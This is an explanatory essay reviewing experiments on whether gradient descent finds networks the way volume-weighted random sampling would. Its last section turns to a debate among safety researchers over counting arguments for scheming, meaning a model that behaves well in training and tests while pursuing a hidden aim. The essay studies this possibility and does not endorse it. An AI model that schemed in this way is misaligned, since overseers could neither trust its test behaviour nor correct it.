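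The optimiser's settings also mattered. When Mingard and colleagues trained with Adam and increased the batch size from 32 to 512, the average error rose from 1.13% to 2.67%. The volumes were the same in both cases, so the difference came from training. They regard this as a secondary effect, because they think volume explains most of the improvement from the 50% error of guessing to about 2%.

The agreement broke down when they gave 20% of the training images random labels. The trained networks then had an average error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for random samples. Functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the random samples but only 24.3% of the trained networks, so training often ended at functions with very little volume. They argue that volume determines the outcome only when the differences in volume are large enough to outweigh everything else that affects training. Noisy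 labels make those differences smaller. Increasing the number of training images from 1,000 to 20,000 improved the agreement.

The approximation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, although the researchers chose wide layers to reduce the error. In the main experiment, it also favoured functions with outputs near 1 or −1 on the training images, whereas guess and check usually requires only that outputs be on the right side of zero.

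### Guess and check with up to 32 images

Chiang and colleagues sampled real networks instead of using an approximation. They used a version of LeNet, a small image network, with more than 10,000 parameters. They repeatedly drew every parameter uniformly between −1 and 1 until the network correctly classified all of its training images. Each training set had 2 to 32 images from two classes of handwritten digits or colour photographs. The same network could also fit the training images while misclassifying the test images.

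To compare the losses of such networks, we have to allow for the size of their weights. If we multiply one layer's weights by ten, the outputs grow tenfold. The classification stays the same, but the network becomes more confident, so its cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification, falls towards zero if all its answers are right. Chiang and colleagues therefore rescaled each layer's weights to a standard length before computing the loss. They then grouped networks with similar losses and compared test accuracy within each group. Random and trained networks were about equally accurate. Among both kinds, networks with lower losses had higher test accuracy, although all of them fitted the training images.

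Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do much better if the networks weren't grouped by loss, because most guess-and-check networks have higher losses. The volume hypothesis also has to explain this difference. A low loss after rescaling roughly means that the training images are far from the decision boundary, which is called having a large margin. If training generalises better because it finds larger margins, comparing only networks with similar losses hides much of its advantage.

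For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used searches that improve a network step by step without gradients, such as pattern search, which changes one parameter at a time. The networks found this way also generalised about as well as those trained with SGD, which suggests that good generalisation doesn't depend on following the gradient. But these searches don't sample by volume, and Chiang and colleagues say the results don't directly support the hypothesis.

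### How much of the result came from initialisation?

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and found that the original study's initialisation had put SGD at a disadvantage. They used each method to find 2,000 networks that fit 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With initial weights between −1 and 1, as in the original study, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images, and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With standard initialisation, which uses smaller weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check stayed about the same, because the scale of the weights doesn't affect which class the network predicts.

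Large initial weights hold SGD back because they make the outputs large. With two classes, the loss on one image is

ln(1 + e^(−z))

where z is the right class's output minus the wrong class's. The slope of this loss has size 1/(1 + e^z), which is 0.27 when z is 1 but only 0.000000002 when z is 20. A network with large outputs therefore almost stops learning as soon as it gets every training image right, even if the decision boundary is very close to some of them. With smaller weights, training continues and the margins grow.

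Peleg and Hein also tested whether SGD's accuracy advantage disappears when the losses are similar. They stopped well-initialised SGD after one pass through the data, when its losses were comparable to those of guess and check. Within groups of similar loss, SGD still had higher average accuracy.

Another experiment started SGD from networks that guess and check had already found, all of which fitted every training image. Further training raised test accuracy in almost every case, and the final networks were about as good as those trained from an ordinary random start. If SGD had no preference among networks that fit the training data, it should not have improved them on average, so this is strong evidence against the volume hypothesis for such small datasets. SGD moved from typical fitting networks towards better ones, which must be rare because random sampling seldom found them.

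Peleg and Hein also disputed the finding that wider networks generalise better under guess and check. Chiang and colleagues had divided each network's output by the product of the lengths of its layers' weights, and Peleg and Hein argue that this isn't comparable across widths. They divided instead by the output's steepest slope with respect to the input, measured at the training and test images, which gives a better estimate of the margin. Among networks with similar losses, accuracy rose with width under the first method and fell under the second.

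Plain averages avoid this problem. By that measure, extra width improved SGD but generally made little difference to guess and check, so the benefit of width came from training. Adding layers made guess and check worse, and SGD stayed the same or got worse, so the harm from depth came from the architecture. Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth hurts when there is more data.

The experiments could not use larger datasets because the number of tries that guess and check needs grows exponentially with the number of images. A random labelling of 32 images is right about once in 4 billion tries with two classes, and once in 10^32 with ten.

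### The Wang–Landau method

A carefully designed random walk can measure volumes that are far too small to find by guess and check. The Wang–Landau algorithm, introduced in 2001 for problems in physics, uses such a walk to estimate the density of states. For a neural network, this is the volume of parameter space with each combination of training and test performance. If every weight is either 1 or −1, it is the number of networks with each combination.

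The method works as follows:

1. Divide the possible results into cells, such as "all training images right and 70% of test images right". Give every cell the same initial estimate, g = 1, and choose a factor f, usually about 2.72.
2. Propose a small random change to the network's weights, and find the cell that the changed network belongs to.
3. Accept the change with probability g(current cell)/g(new cell), or always if this ratio is above 1.
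4. Multiply g by f for the cell where the walk now is, even if it hasn't moved, and add one to that cell's count of visits.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the visits are spread almost evenly, for example until every cell has at least 80% of the average. Then reset the counts, replace f by its square root and start again from step 2. Stop when f is very close to 1.

The rule in step 3 makes the walk visit rare cells more often than guess and check does. Suppose only one network in 1,000 fits the data, and each proposed change picks a network at random. Guess and check finds the fitting network once in 1,000 draws on average. If the estimates are right, g is 999 times as large for the failing networks as for the fitting one. The walk then accepts every proposed move to the fitting network but only one in 999 of the proposed moves away from it, so it spends half its time there.

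The estimates are wrong at first, but step 4 corrects them. The walk raises g for every cell it visits too often, which makes it less likely to return to that cell. Smaller values of f then refine the estimates. When the visits stay evenly spread, the ratios between the values of g are close to the true volume ratios.

*Density of states in neural networks* (2024) used this method to measure how many networks have each level of training error. To test the volume hypothesis, we also need to measure test accuracy. Among the cells where networks classify every training image correctly, the one with the largest g gives the test accuracy that guess and check would most likely reach if we could run it long enough.

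### Random networks that match or beat trained ones

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this approach on four tasks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*. For larger networks, they treated the weights like the positions of atoms in a simulated molecule, so that all the weights could move at once. At each level of training loss, they compared the test performance of the networks with the most volume to the average test performance of networks trained by SGD to the same loss.

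| Task | Training examples | Adjustable parameters | Which did better at equal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coloured spirals | 40 | 116 or more | High-volume networks |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | High-volume networks |
| Handwritten digits | 250 | 362 | High-volume networks, generally |
| Properties of polymers | about 450 | 38,501 | High-volume networks, slightly, or equal |

High-volume networks with 43,604 parameters also had a strong advantage in a further test on 2,500 colour photographs. The polymer task used a pretrained language model, but the researchers kept almost all of it fixed and sampled only a small network that took its output as input.

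Yang and colleagues checked their digit results with a slow physical simulation at low temperature. Test accuracy gradually rose to the level the Wang–Landau method had predicted, which is good evidence that the volume estimates were right.

The advantage shrank in wider networks. Yang and colleagues tested widths from 30 to 1,000 units on a regression task with 250 training points, and the advantage had disappeared at 1,000 units, where the network had over a million parameters. People usually use wide networks, so the clearest results come from the networks least like those used in practice. The digit network was especially small. Yang and colleagues call it overparameterised because it had more parameters (362) than training images (250), but with ten outputs per image, the training set could impose far more than 362 constraints.

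The limits on the weights may also have affected the comparison. The random walk capped each weight's magnitude at 2/√W, where W is the width of the network, to keep the volume finite. If the trained weights were free to grow, SGD could have lowered the cross-entropy loss partly by making the network's predictions more confident. The trained networks would then have had smaller margins than the random networks at the same loss.

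### How the lead changes with more data

Pakman and colleagues suspected that guess and check had done badly because the datasets were small. In June 2026, they used the Wang–Landau method to study training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes, either handwritten digits or clothing. Every weight was 1 or −1, so the base network's 75,958 weights gave about 10^22,866 possible networks. A deeper version had 76,282 weights and a wider one had 151,862.

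Each step of the walk flipped three to nine weights and then tested the new network on all the training images and 10,000 test images. To save time, several walks covered different ranges of accuracy and occasionally exchanged networks. The longest run took 645 hours.

The table shows how many percentage points higher test accuracy was with gradient descent than with random sampling. Here gradient descent used the full training set at every step.

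| Task and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| Digits, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| Digits, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Clothing, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Clothing, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Clothing, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

Training's lead fell by about half or more in every row between 30 and 600 images, but it was still at least five points at 600. The decline was steady except for the deeper network on digits, where the lead rose again between 300 and 600 images. With mini-batches, the lead also rose slightly over that range in three of the six cases. These increases may be noise, because they are small compared with the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of four to six points for the deeper network.

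Part of the decline on digits occurs because there is less room for a large difference when both methods are accurate. For the base network with 30 images, the error was 71.5% for random sampling and 41.3% for training, so random sampling made 1.7 times as many mistakes. With 600 images, the errors were 25.0% and 11.5%, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio also rose for the other two networks, so by this measure random sampling fell further behind on digits as the data grew. On clothing, the ratio fell for all three networks, from between 1.5 and 1.7 to between 1.2 and 1.6, which is stronger evidence that training's advantage shrinks.

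The size of gradient descent's lead over random sampling also depends on how well the networks were trained. Weights limited to 1 and −1 can't take small gradient steps, so Pakman and colleagues used BinaryConnect, which adjusts a continuous copy of each weight and uses only the copy's sign to compute the output. They used the same learning rate throughout. Mini-batch training did worse than full-batch training in 16 of 18 cases, sometimes with large differences between runs, which suggests that better settings might have improved the mini-batch results. Since changing the initialisation alone raised SGD's accuracy from 83.6% to 96.3% in Peleg and Hein's experiment, a modest lead over random sampling may partly reflect poor tuning.

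The density curves also became more sharply peaked as the number of images grew, so a random interpolating network was more likely to have a test accuracy close to the typical value. In five of six comparisons, random sampling did slightly better with the wider network than with the base one, whereas Peleg and Hein had found little effect of width.

Theory also predicts that random interpolating networks improve with more data. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends the guarantee of Buzaglo and colleagues to deep networks with continuous weights, again assuming that a much smaller network can explain the data. But these theorems don't compare random networks with trained ones, so they don't predict whether the lead will disappear.

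### Why do the studies disagree?

Pakman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the amount of data. They say Yang and colleagues used large samples, unlike Peleg and Hein. But Yang and colleagues' spiral task had only 40 training points, and their digit task had 250 images. High-volume networks did better on both, while Pakman and colleagues found that training did better with 300 and 600 images, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation.

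The number of examples per parameter might matter more. Yang and colleagues' digit network had about 0.7 images per parameter, compared with 0.008 for Pakman and colleagues' base network with 600 images. This would also explain why the advantage of high-volume networks faded with width. But random sampling did as well as training in Mingard and colleagues' main experiment, where the network had only about 0.005 images per parameter (10,000 images for about 1.9 million parameters).

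The requirement that the random networks had to meet fits the results better:

| Study | Training examples | Requirement for random networks | Better on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mingard and colleagues, main experiment | 10,000 | Outputs near the target values | About equal |
| Chiang and colleagues | 2 to 32 | Right answers and a similar rescaled loss | About equal |
| Peleg and Hein | Up to 32 | Right answers | Trained |
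| Yang and colleagues | 40 to 2,500 | The same training loss | Random or about equal |
| Pakman and colleagues | 30 to 600 | Right answers | Trained |

Trained networks did better than random networks when the random ones only had to classify the training images correctly. This makes sense because, in high dimensions, a random network that meets a requirement tends to only just meet it, so its decision boundary may pass very close to some training images. Training continues to lower the loss after every image is classified correctly, which moves the boundary away from the images. Requiring the random networks to have an equally low loss removes much of the difference between the two groups.

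This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the studies also differ in their networks, tasks and training methods. Peleg and Hein's one-pass experiment is evidence against it, since SGD did better even among networks with similar losses. A more direct test would use the Wang–Landau method on one set of networks and compare the results with those of well-tuned training, once at equal training accuracy and once at equal margins.

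If the explanation is right, a weaker form of the volume hypothesis could still hold. Volume would explain why most networks with a low loss generalise well, but not why training reaches losses and margins that are rare among networks that give the right answers. Even then, equal accuracy would not show that random sampling and gradient descent find the same functions. Of these five studies, only Mingard and colleagues compared individual functions, and they relied on the infinite-width approximation.

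The experiments that sampled real networks are also very small. Their largest training set had 2,500 images, while the full set of handwritten digits has 60,000. In Pakman and colleagues' results, training's lead over random sampling shrinks as the training set grows from 30 to 600 images, but we can't tell from these results whether it would reach zero on the full dataset or level off at a few points.

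## When does gradient descent depart from volume, and why?

Gradient descent doesn't sample by volume even in the simplest valley, because it moves faster in steep directions than in shallow ones. How much this matters depends on which version of the volume hypothesis we test.

### Strong and weak versions

Scherlis and Belrose start with the claim that training draws networks from the Bayesian posterior. The softer version of guess and check produces this distribution by keeping high-loss networks less often. If the claim were true, two equally large sets of networks with the same loss would be equally likely outcomes, wherever they were in parameter space.

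Under a weaker version, the chance that training ends in a solution region is proportional to the region's volume, but training may still reach some networks within that region more often than others.

Scherlis and Belrose also endorse a third version, which is weaker still. Let V(A) be the chance that a random draw falls in region A, and P(A) the chance that training ends there. For any two regions A and B,

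log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [V(A)/V(B)] + log [F(A)/F(B)]

where F(A) = P(A)/V(A) measures how strongly training funnels networks into A. The second version requires the funnelling term to be zero. The third only requires it to be smaller than the volume term.

The volume term can be huge in high dimensions, but the funnelling term can grow just as fast. In the earlier example of two balls in 100 dimensions, B had 2^100 times the volume of A. Training multiplied A's share by 4^100 and left B's unchanged, so nearly every successful run ended in A. Even the third version therefore failed.

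### Why the strong version fails inside one region

The loss ½(x² + 100y²) has a curvature of 1 along x and 100 along y. Suppose we draw both starting coordinates from the same bell curve. With very small steps, gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum along an axis with curvature h by e^(−ht), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate.

At t = 0.05, the spread along x is 95% of its initial value and the spread along y is 0.67%, a ratio of e^4.95, or about 141. Sampling by volume would give a ratio of √100 = 10, because the width of a solution region along an axis is proportional to 1/√h. Gradient descent reaches this ratio at about t = 0.023, but by t = 0.1 its ratio is about 20,000. The runs end up along the valley floor, each close to where it started in the shallow direction.

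Equal random noise in every direction would bring the ratio back to 10, as it does in the random walks researchers use to estimate learning coefficients. Scherlis and Belrose say the strong version is true of these walks in principle, but only after unrealistically long runs. But the noise in ordinary SGD is stronger in steeper directions. If its variance were proportional to the curvature, the two spreads would be equal.

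This calculation doesn't refute the weaker versions, because every run still ends in the same valley. Testing those versions requires a problem with both good and bad solutions.

### A problem where random solutions provably fail

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) studies how to reconstruct a hidden low-rank matrix from a few measurements, each of which is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row, so if the first row is (1, 2) and the second row starts with 3, the second row's other entry must be 6. Without the restriction on rank, that entry could be anything.

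The network produces its answer W by multiplying d weight matrices:

W = W_d × … × W₂ × W₁

Some versions also apply a nonlinear function between the layers. The width k is the size of the inner matrices. It is always large enough for W to have any rank, so any preference for a low-rank answer has to come from volume or from training. The test error covers only combinations of entries that the measurements leave undetermined.

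The first theorem concerns networks that are wide relative to their depth. As the width k grows, guess and check's chance of a low test error approaches that of a single random draw that ignores the data. With Gaussian weights, the difference between the two chances shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. The theorem covers linear networks and networks with some nonlinear activation functions, such as tanh.

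The proof relies on each entry of W being a sum of contributions from many hidden units. As the width grows, the entries approach independent bell-curve distributions, so fitting the measured combinations gives no information about the unmeasured ones. In the small example above, a very wide random network that got 1, 2 and 3 right would fill the last entry with a random number centred on zero.

Gradient descent can do much better. Alexander and colleagues cite a theorem showing that, with two linear layers and sufficiently varied measurements, gradient descent almost always reaches a low test error if it starts from very small random weights.

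A network with output ab shows why small initial weights favour low rank. If the target is s and the weights start equal and tiny, both at first grow in proportion to e^(st). Suppose the measurements point to a true pattern with strength 1 and a false one with strength 0.1. By time 7, the weights for the true pattern have grown about 1,100-fold, while those for the false one have only doubled. Once the true pattern fits the data, the error driving the false one disappears.

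The cited theorem applies only if the starting weights are extremely small. Their variance must shrink at least as fast as k^(−13.5), where k is the width, and this is 10^(−27) at a width of 100. A random draw from such a distribution would almost never fit the data, so gradient descent's success here depends on starting near zero as well as on following the slope.

The second theorem concerns networks that are deep relative to their width. It assumes linear layers, a hidden matrix of rank one, and random weights rescaled so that their product always has the same size. Under these assumptions, the chance that guess and check returns a network whose test error exceeds a fixed multiple of the training threshold is at most proportional to 1/d.

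The proof uses the fact that a random matrix stretches some directions more than others. These differences compound when the matrices are multiplied. If every layer stretched one direction 1.5 times as much as the rest, 20 layers would stretch it about 3,300 times as much. A deep random product is therefore close to a rank-one matrix. Any two different rank-one matrices give different measurements, so a nearly rank-one matrix that fits the measurements must be close to the hidden matrix.

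Experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements agreed with both theorems. With two layers, guess and check got worse as the width increased, until it was no better than chance. At width five, it improved as the depth increased to ten, and approached the accuracy of gradient descent. Gradient descent did well throughout, although less so with one of the nonlinear functions.

The width theorem shows that volume can be useless as a guide to generalisation, but not that this happens in image networks. Each column of W is the network's response to one of a set of perpendicular inputs, and in the very wide random networks the theorem covers, these responses are independent. Photographs of the same digit resemble one another, so fitting some of them constrains the network's outputs on the rest. This may be why the infinitely wide networks that Mingard and colleagues sampled did well on digits.

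The depth theorem also covers only the case where the right answer has rank one, and random deep products tend towards rank one anyway. On images, Peleg and Hein found that extra layers made guess and check worse.

### Steps too large for steep valleys

Gradient descent with learning rate η can't settle in a valley whose curvature is above 2/η, as the earlier example with the loss (1 − ab)² showed. Along an axis with curvature h, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, so the distance grows when h is above 2/η. Guess and check could still find such a valley.

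Networks often train close to this limit. *Can Stability be Detrimental?* (Wang and Roberts, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which the largest curvature rose to about 2/η and stayed there while the loss kept falling, though unevenly. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

Wang and Roberts show what happens beyond the stability limit in a network with two weights, a and b, and the loss (ab)². At their starting point, a = −0.1 and b = 10, the curvature along a is 200. A learning rate of 0.011 is stable only up to a curvature of about 182, so each step multiplies a by about −1.2. As a grows in magnitude, gradient descent moves b towards zero, which reduces the curvature along a. Once b is below about 9.5, a begins to shrink, and training settles in a flatter part of the valley. In their experiments on standard image datasets, a larger learning rate improved generalisation only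 once it was above the stability limit.

Large steps usually strengthen gradient descent's bias toward large regions, because they keep it from settling in steep regions, which tend to be small. But a single very steep axis is enough to keep it from settling in a region, and that axis hardly affects the region's volume. If the largest region has such an axis, large steps push gradient descent into smaller regions.

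Seeking flatness too strongly can also stall training. *Flatland* (Galli, Fox and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to choose steps about as large as gradient descent can take and still converge. In some runs on image tasks, training quickly reached regions where the steepest curvature was as low as possible, but the network had learned little there and the loss barely fell for many steps. Limiting the step size kept training in valleys with slightly higher curvature, and the runs that had failed then succeeded.

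A flat solution with a low training loss may still generalise badly. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) reports experiments in which larger learning rates caused more hidden units to respond to only a few training examples each. Such a unit adds little to the average curvature, so training can be stable even if the unit's weights are large and its output is wrong on new inputs.

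### Noise from mini-batches

Noise that is equal in every direction pushes gradient descent towards regions with more volume. Larsson (2026) calculates how such noise moves a network along a surface of solutions in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*. For the loss x²y², the solutions are the two axes. At a point on the x-axis, the curvature across the axis is 2x², so the noise spreads y more widely when x is small. Averaging the slope over these fluctuations gives a pull towards the origin of strength 1/x, which is 0.5 at x = 2 and 10 at x = 0.1. The network therefore drifts towards the point where the axes cross, which is where the low-loss region is widest.

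For a large class of smooth losses, the calculation suggests that the network moves towards solutions with lower learning coefficients. Larsson derives the motion on each part of the solution surface but does not prove that the noisy process converges to it. The motion would end at the most degenerate solution the network can reach along the surface, even if a larger region exists elsewhere.

Real mini-batch noise is not equal in every direction, and it can favour sharp solutions. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, use the approximation that SGD with a small learning rate behaves as if it were minimising

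L + (η/4) × (average squared length of the mini-batch gradient)

Among solutions with the same loss L, SGD therefore tends toward those whose gradients fluctuate least. Xu and colleagues derived exactly which solutions these are for deep linear networks trained on noisy labels. Outputs with noisier labels cause larger fluctuations, so SGD makes those outputs less sensitive to the weights and lets the others become more sensitive.

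SGD finds the flattest solution only if the label noise is the same in every direction of the output space. For a very deep network with two outputs and a simple target, Xu and colleagues' formula gives a solution about 3 times as sharp as the flattest one if one output has 10 times as much noise as the other, and about 26 times as sharp if it has 100 times as much. Small nonlinear networks, including transformers, showed the same trend. When the team switched a linear network to full-batch training, which has no mini-batch noise, the sharpening stopped.

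In the linear model, the flat and sharp solutions give the same outputs on the training inputs, and a sharper solution doesn't necessarily have less volume. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that SGD noise always pushes training toward flat solutions than against the volume hypothesis. The effect also depends on labels that the network can't fit exactly, because the noise disappears when the network fits every label.

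*Almost Bayesian* falls between the strong volume hypothesis and its rejection. It models the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. Within one part of parameter space, the networks settle into a distribution similar to the Bayesian posterior, but adjusted for how easily SGD can reach each place, so volume matters only where training can reach it. The derivation assumes large batches and noise that is roughly equal in all directions late in training.

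### Adaptive optimisers

Adam scales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that this counteracts the tendency to find solutions in high-volume regions. They regard Adam as an approximation to natural gradient descent, which measures the length of a step by how much the network's outputs change.

With small enough steps, natural gradient descent takes the same path through function space however we parameterise the network. Volumes do depend on the parameterisation, so volume could affect the outcome only through the choice of starting point. This might explain why Adam often generalises worse than SGD, but Scherlis and Belrose don't test that explanation.

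### Early commitment

Early training can have lasting effects. Wang and Roberts found that starting with a large learning rate improved generalisation even when they reduced it later. If a run settles into one part of the space while its loss is still high, the volumes at that loss matter more than the volumes at the final loss.

The region with the larger volume may differ between the two stages. Suppose the volume of region A at a loss threshold c is c^50, and that of region B is 10^15 × c^60. At a threshold of 0.1, B is 10^5 times as large as A. At 0.001, A is 10^15 times as large as B. If the probability of a run entering each region were proportional to its volume at a loss of 0.1, and the run could not switch later, it would almost always end in B. Early commitment can therefore favor the region with the smaller final volume, although it strengthens the preference for the larger one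 if the same region is larger at both stages.

### Grokking as slow relaxation

Training may also depart from volume at first and return to it later. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, propose this as an explanation of grokking, in which a network fits the training data long before it generalises. They trained a small transformer on half of all possible pairs of numbers to give the remainder when the sum of a pair is divided by 67. They used a version of the Wang–Landau method to estimate the volume at each combination of training loss and test accuracy.

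At low training losses, networks that generalised occupied the most volume. But AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, first found networks that had only memorised the training pairs. Test accuracy rose much later, towards the level of the highest-volume networks. The volume estimates showed no barrier of especially rare networks that training had to cross to get there.

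Zhang and colleagues compare this to the formation of glass. When a liquid cools too quickly, its molecules get stuck in a disordered arrangement and then slowly settle into a more stable one. Similarly, the network's loss falls so fast that its weights get stuck in a memorising state, and they then change slowly because the gradients are tiny at low loss. On this account, fast optimisation first drives the weights away from solutions that occupy more volume, and the later relaxation moves them towards those solutions.

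Some of their other results support this. When they fixed the length of the weight vector at 30, the delay mostly disappeared and training stayed close to the highest-volume networks. They also built an optimiser called WanD, which adds noise and pushes the network away from losses it has visited often. Networks trained with WanD generalised after about 2,000 steps, almost as soon as they fit the training data. On a harder formula, x³ + xy² + y, the trained networks never generalised, and neither did the highest-volume networks.

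The missing barrier on the volume map doesn't rule out obstacles in parameter space, because two networks with similar loss and accuracy may be far apart there. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) makes the related criticism that the volume analysis shows generalising solutions are accessible but doesn't directly describe how training reaches them.

Fan and colleagues found that the region around a network shrank as the network grokked. They suggested that generalising solutions are individually small but numerous. If so, their finding is compatible with the account, because Zhang and colleagues measured total volume, and many small regions can have a large total volume.

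Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, is another possible explanation for the delay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) analyses training with weak decay of strength λ. The weights first follow nearly the same path as they would without decay. They then drift along the surface they have reached, getting smaller over a time proportional to 1/λ. If decay is ten times weaker, this second phase begins about ten times later.

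This explanation doesn't involve volume. WanD found generalising networks with a weight length of about 175, so small weights aren't necessary for generalisation on this task. But AdamW does shrink the weights, and its delay may still come from the slow drift.

Even after grokking, a trained network can be very different from a typical high-volume one. *The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared a network trained with AdamW to a high-volume network on the addition task. Both had a weight length of 30 and a test accuracy of 100%. The researchers then trained both networks to memorise 500 random examples while continuing to train them on the original data. Test accuracy on addition fell to about 75% for the AdamW network, but only to about 95% for the high-volume one.

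The two networks had also solved the task differently. In one of the attention matrices, the AdamW network effectively used about 2 independent directions, compared with 97 in the high-volume network. As in wide matrix factorisation, gradient descent had found a low-rank solution even though most of the volume was high-rank. Low rank led to the right answer in matrix factorisation, but here both networks had the right answer and the low-rank one was easier to disrupt. The comparison can't show that volume caused the difference, because there was only one network of each kind and the AdamW network had a lower training loss.

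## Can volume tell us whether a trained model is likely to have deceptive aims?

Two networks can score equally well and still work very differently inside, as the two that had learned modular addition did. AI safety researchers worry in particular about a model that does its task well because good behaviour in training serves some other aim, rather than because the task is what it aims at. They call such a model a schemer, and the phenomenon scheming or deceptive alignment. Test scores can't distinguish a schemer from a model that aims at the task if the schemer also behaves well in tests. Some people have therefore tried to estimate how likely schemers are from the number of possible models of each kind.

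### The counting argument

The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith sets out the argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during each episode, or practice run. A model that wanted gold coins in the episode, or the reward itself, would score highly, but both goals are fairly specific. A schemer could want almost anything beyond the episode, such as paperclips or staples for all time, as long as scoring well now would help it get what it wants later. There seem to be far more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring models of other kinds, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

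Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doubts its last step. The step works if training is equally likely to select any individual high-scoring model, but training may find some kinds of model more easily than others. Similarly, if a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, counting restaurants is a poor way to guess where he ate.

Training might also overcome a very large ratio of schemer-like goals to other goals. Carlsmith imagines a ratio of 2^100 to 1. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of candidate goals, 100 extra steps are enough to cancel that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. But this works only if something favours the non-schemers, such as the computation they save by not reasoning about when to behave well.

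Carlsmith finds another version, the "hazy counting argument", more persuasive. Many different goals would lead a model to scheme, so unless we have good reason to think that training avoids schemers, we should take the possibility seriously. The number of goals still matters. A model could also behave well in training because it wants its developers to get pay rises, but that explanation requires one particular goal, so it deserves much less weight. Carlsmith admits that the hazy argument is informal and unprincipled.

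### Would the same reasoning predict that networks never generalise?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), on the AI Optimists blog. (Belrose is also one of the two researchers who improved the estimates of local volume.) They pointed out that a similar count would rule out generalisation, which networks routinely achieve.

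Their example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. With 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign a sum to every pair. About 10^430,096,561 of these get all the training examples right. Of those, only about 1 in 10^185,000,000 get even half of the other pairs right. If training were equally likely to pick any function that fits the data, the network would essentially never learn to add. Wider networks also usually generalise better, whereas the count implies that they should generalise worse because they can represent more bad functions.

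Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. Its answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If the only two outcomes are "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a 50% chance. They think the hazy argument fails for the same reason, since the same reasoning would wrongly predict that networks overfit, because there are many ways to do so. They also doubt that networks have a separate component for a goal, which training could make about paperclips as easily as about coins. They think a network learns many habits that depend on context, which may or may not be useful to describe as a goal. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

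Carlsmith answered that it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had evidence against it. Learning that Bob played golf in a city full of cinemas tells us something about his leisure but little about his taste in food. Likewise, the finding that training avoids overfitting is evidence against schemers only if the same bias in training makes both less likely.

I think this is a fair reply, because a schemer is not an overfitted network.

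A model with deceptive aims does well on new examples that resemble its training data, so experiments on test accuracy, including all those on the volume hypothesis, can't distinguish it from a model with the intended aim. But this argument only keeps the question open, and gives no reason to prefer a probability of 30% to one of 1%.

### Counting functions and counting parameters

Evan Hubinger had presented a counting argument in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He replied to Belrose and Pope that they should have counted parameter settings or programs rather than functions, because many settings can compute the same function.

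A toy network with 20 parameters, each either 0 or 1, shows how much this matters. Suppose the network computes the right rule whenever five of the parameters have particular values, whatever the other 15 are. Then 2^15 settings compute the same function. Suppose the network can instead memorise the training examples when 12 parameters have particular values, and the other eight determine its answers to new inputs. Then 2^8 settings memorise the examples, and each computes a different function.

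| Kind of solution | Functions | Parameter settings |
|---|---|---|
| Right rule | 1 | 32,768 |
| Memorising | 256 | 256 |

Functions that memorise outnumber functions that follow the rule by 256 to 1, but parameter settings that produce the rule outnumber those that produce memorisation by 128 to 1. Real networks are more like the count of settings, since simple functions take up most of their parameter space.

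Hubinger's reply therefore counters the comparison with overfitting, but it also makes the original argument much harder to make, because listing paperclips, staples and other possible goals is closer to counting functions than to counting parameter settings. Hubinger accepts that nobody understands parameter space well enough to do the right count effectively. Belrose thinks the right calculation would use the initialisation distribution, and wouldn't call that a counting argument, because it doesn't assume that unknown outcomes are equally likely. Both agree that counting functions is a mistake, but they disagree about whether there is any reason to expect the better calculation to favour schemers.

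### What a count over parameters might give

The result depends on how tightly each kind of aim constrains the parameters. Suppose there are 1,000 scheming goals for every intended one, and that a schemer needs extra machinery to work out when good behaviour serves its goal. If the machinery adds two constrained directions, each with a tolerance of a tenth of the range, each schemer has a hundredth of the intended model's volume, and schemers together have ten times its volume. If it adds four, schemers together have only a tenth of the intended model's volume. Even if there were 2^100 (about 10^30) scheming goals for every intended one, 31 extra constraints would leave schemers with less total volume than the intended model.

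A large model could easily need more than 31 parameters for such reasoning. But it may need the same reasoning for its ordinary work, in which case scheming would add few or no constraints.

Scheming goals might also be simpler, since many different goals could lead to scheming and training could select the simplest. Carlsmith estimates that if a model has 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals, it takes about 50 bits to point to a typical one. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith concludes that the advantage is probably very small.

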